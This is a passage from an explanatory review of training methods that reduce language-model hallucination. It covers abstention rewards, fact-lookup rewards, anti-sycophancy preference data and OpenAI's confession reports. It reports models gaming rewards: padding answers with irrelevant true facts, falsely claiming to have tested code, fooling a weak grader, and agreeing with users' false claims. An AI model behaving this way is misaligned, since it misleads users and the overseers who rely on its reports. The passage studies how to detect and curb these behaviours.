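The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and abstains 10%. The reward favours correct answers and abstentions equally, so in the ideal case training removes the wrong answers and keeps correct answers and abstentions in their original 3:1 ratio. The trained model would then be correct 75% of the time and abstain 25%. If the starting model had never answered correctly, the trained model would abstain every time.

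After training, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model still guesses a lot, since about 60% of the answers it gives are false.

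When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy barely changed, from 20.2% to 20.6%. The training didn't teach the model more facts, but it made it much less likely to present its guesses as facts. This is good evidence that the method can suppress guessing, but it doesn't show that a reward caused the guessing.

The researchers also trained the same model in other ways. In the next table, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false in long answers and the share of short answers that are wrong. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of responses.

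| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reward for having no contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The third row gives modest support to the view that graders reward convincing falsehoods. The judge rated responses from 0 to 10, and in one example, correcting a factual error raised the response's rating by only 0.1. Training on the judge's ratings raised the error rate of long answers, but only by 3.5 percentage points, and by 1.9 points with the smaller model. Short answers became slightly more accurate. The difference between the third and last rows is much larger, which shows how much the choice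 of grader can matter.

Training with the contradiction check cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6. Most of the lost claims were false, as the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the penalty for drift was too weak, though, training produced very short, uninformative answers. The researchers also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks, which makes the preserved AlpacaEval score less surprising.

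This reward would probably be less effective against invented citations. Web pages seldom state that a particular paper doesn't exist, so a made-up reference may contradict none of them and score 1. Requiring supporting evidence for each claim would penalise made-up references, but it would also penalise true claims whenever the search missed the evidence.

### True statements that don't answer the question

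A model can satisfy a reward for supported claims with statements that are true but unhelpful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes is, it said he was an immigration attorney, offered to talk about immigration law instead, and then gave many correct facts about it.

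Their final design scores each response with

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B.$$

$T$ is the number of checkable claims, and $F$ is the number of those that a web search supports. $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the response above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

With the first term alone, a short, safe answer can score higher than a detailed one. Four supported claims out of four score 0.80, while 40 out of 50 score 0.78. Adding the term weighted by $\lambda$ reverses the order if $\lambda$ is 0.1, with the detailed answer scoring 1.16 and the short one 0.96 (using natural logarithms). But this term doesn't measure whether the extra facts are relevant to the question. The table shows the results as the researchers added terms, averaged over six test sets.

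| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and some detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more detail ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

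The model in the third row does best on supported claims, but its answers were the least preferred. The researchers found that it was adding general facts that had little to do with the question. Its answers contain fewer hallucinations, but the training has replaced some of them with padding. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points compared with the precision-only reward.

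The relevance judge doesn't check facts, so it could in principle bring back a preference for convincing falsehoods. Precision fell only slightly, which suggests that any such effect was small, probably because the factual term was weighted much more heavily. But automated graders did all the scoring, and nobody checked the results by hand. In the contradiction-check paper, a reward for supported claims lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. That reward apparently had no relevance term, so the result isn't a fair test of the full design.

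Other teams have added similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual reward with a preference model's score and a length penalty. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the factuality of each reasoning step as well as the correctness of the final answer, so a false step can lower the score of a solution that reaches the right answer.

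### Preference data that don't favour agreement

If graders favour agreement with the user, a developer can change the data they produce. For example, the developer can include each question twice, once with a user who suggests the right answer and once with a user who suggests a wrong one, and mark the true response as better both times. The response that agrees with the user is then marked better in only half of the pairs, so agreement no longer predicts which response is better. The developer has to know the right answers, so this works best on questions where a fact-checking reward would also be possible.

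In the Olmo 3 experiments, swapping the preference labels almost stopped the trained model from giving in to false objections. But the swap is a poor remedy, since it also trains the model to imitate a weaker model in other respects.

A developer could instead subtract a penalty $c$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues' model of preference training implies how large this penalty must be. In the example used earlier, every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the most persuasive 10% score 3. Training stops increasing agreement if

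$$c\ge\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-\beta}+0.1\,e^{3\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. The penalty has to be at least 0.85 when $\beta=1$ and 1.85 when $\beta=2$. As the optimisation gets stronger, the required penalty approaches 3, the score of the most persuasive responses. A correction that works in a short trial could therefore fail in a longer run.

The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right, and so reward a different kind of falsehood.

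Even a perfect correction for sycophancy would leave most other hallucinations in place. In the legal study, accepting a false premise contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated responses. Some questions had deliberately false premises, and the tools often corrected them. Sycophancy may matter much more in ordinary conversation, where users push back and state opinions.

### Confessions

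OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes a method that leaves the reward for the answer unchanged. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of this report, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

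Suppose a model earns an extra point for its answer by falsely claiming to have tested some code. If it lost that point by admitting the claim was false, training would favour hiding the falsehood. With separate rewards for the answer and the confession, the model keeps the point and also earns a reward for confessing honestly.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model then wrote that it hadn't followed the instruction.

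OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would have been 22% if the model broke instructions in 20% of responses, but 5.5% if it broke them in 80%.

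OpenAI also trained the model against a weak grader that it could fool. Its answers got better according to the weak grader but worse according to a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate, even though a similarly weak grader scored them, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one that satisfies the grader.

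This result is encouraging for detecting rewarded falsehoods, because it suggests that a grader too weak to keep a model's answers honest may still be able to train the model to report on them honestly. Confessions probably work best when the model can tell what it did wrong, such as breaking an instruction or skipping a test. If a model has learned a wrong birthday, its confession is likely to repeat the error. OpenAI says nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed a mistake. When the model is guessing, its confession could at least report its uncertainty.

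Confessions also don't prevent false answers. A user who never sees the confession still gets the false answer presented as fact, so the method is mainly useful for monitoring, or for a system that withholds an answer when the confession reports a problem. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computing power.

### Methods that help with more than one kind of error

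The table gives the most likely effect of each method on each kind of false output. Several entries are inferences from how the methods work, because few experiments separated the three kinds.

| Method | Mistakes | Rewarded guessing | Rewarded falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Supplies missing facts, but doesn't fix bad reasoning | Leaves less to guess about, but the habit remains | Little direct effect |
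| Repeated sampling | Catches unstable errors | Catches scattered guesses | Mostly misses them |
| Penalty for wrong answers, with an answer key | Can teach abstention where the model lacks the answer | Reduces or removes the incentive | Works only if the key is right |
| Reward that looks up facts | Suppresses errors without adding much knowledge | Reduces or removes the incentive | Reduces the incentive where the evidence is available |
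| Preference data corrected for sycophancy | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces false agreement |
| Confessions | Miss errors the model doesn't notice | Can reveal uncertainty | Can reveal the falsehood, but don't remove it |

One could object that these categories matter little in practice, because the same false birthday may come from missing knowledge, a reward for guessing and a grader that favours definite answers. A developer could therefore try every method and keep whatever lowers the error rate. Some methods do address more than one kind of false output. A grader that looks up facts, for example, penalises both wrong guesses and convincing falsehoods, without anyone having to tell them apart.

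Methods built for one kind of error often help with another, as the objection says, but the causes of errors still affect which ones remain. In the TruthRL results for Llama, giving the model retrieved documents without further training raised accuracy but hardly changed the share of wrong answers, because the model also abstained less. Training with the three-valued reward, without documents, more than halved that share. A developer who had tried only retrieval could therefore have concluded that the remaining errors were unavoidable.

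A method that reduces one kind of error can make another kind worse. Retrieval lets a model attach real sources to its claims, including claims that the sources don't support. A grader who doesn't open the sources may prefer a false answer with a real citation to an admission that the search found nothing. Rewarding a model for consistent answers could reduce scattered guesses, but it would also reward any false answer that the model gives consistently.

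Developers can learn more about what a method changed by testing the model once with abstention allowed and once with an answer required. If the method raises accuracy when an answer is required, the model can produce more right answers than before. If that accuracy stays the same and wrong answers fall only when the model may abstain, as on PopQA, the method has mainly changed which questions the model answers. Neither test would reveal a grader's preference for false citations, because someone has to open the sources to find it.
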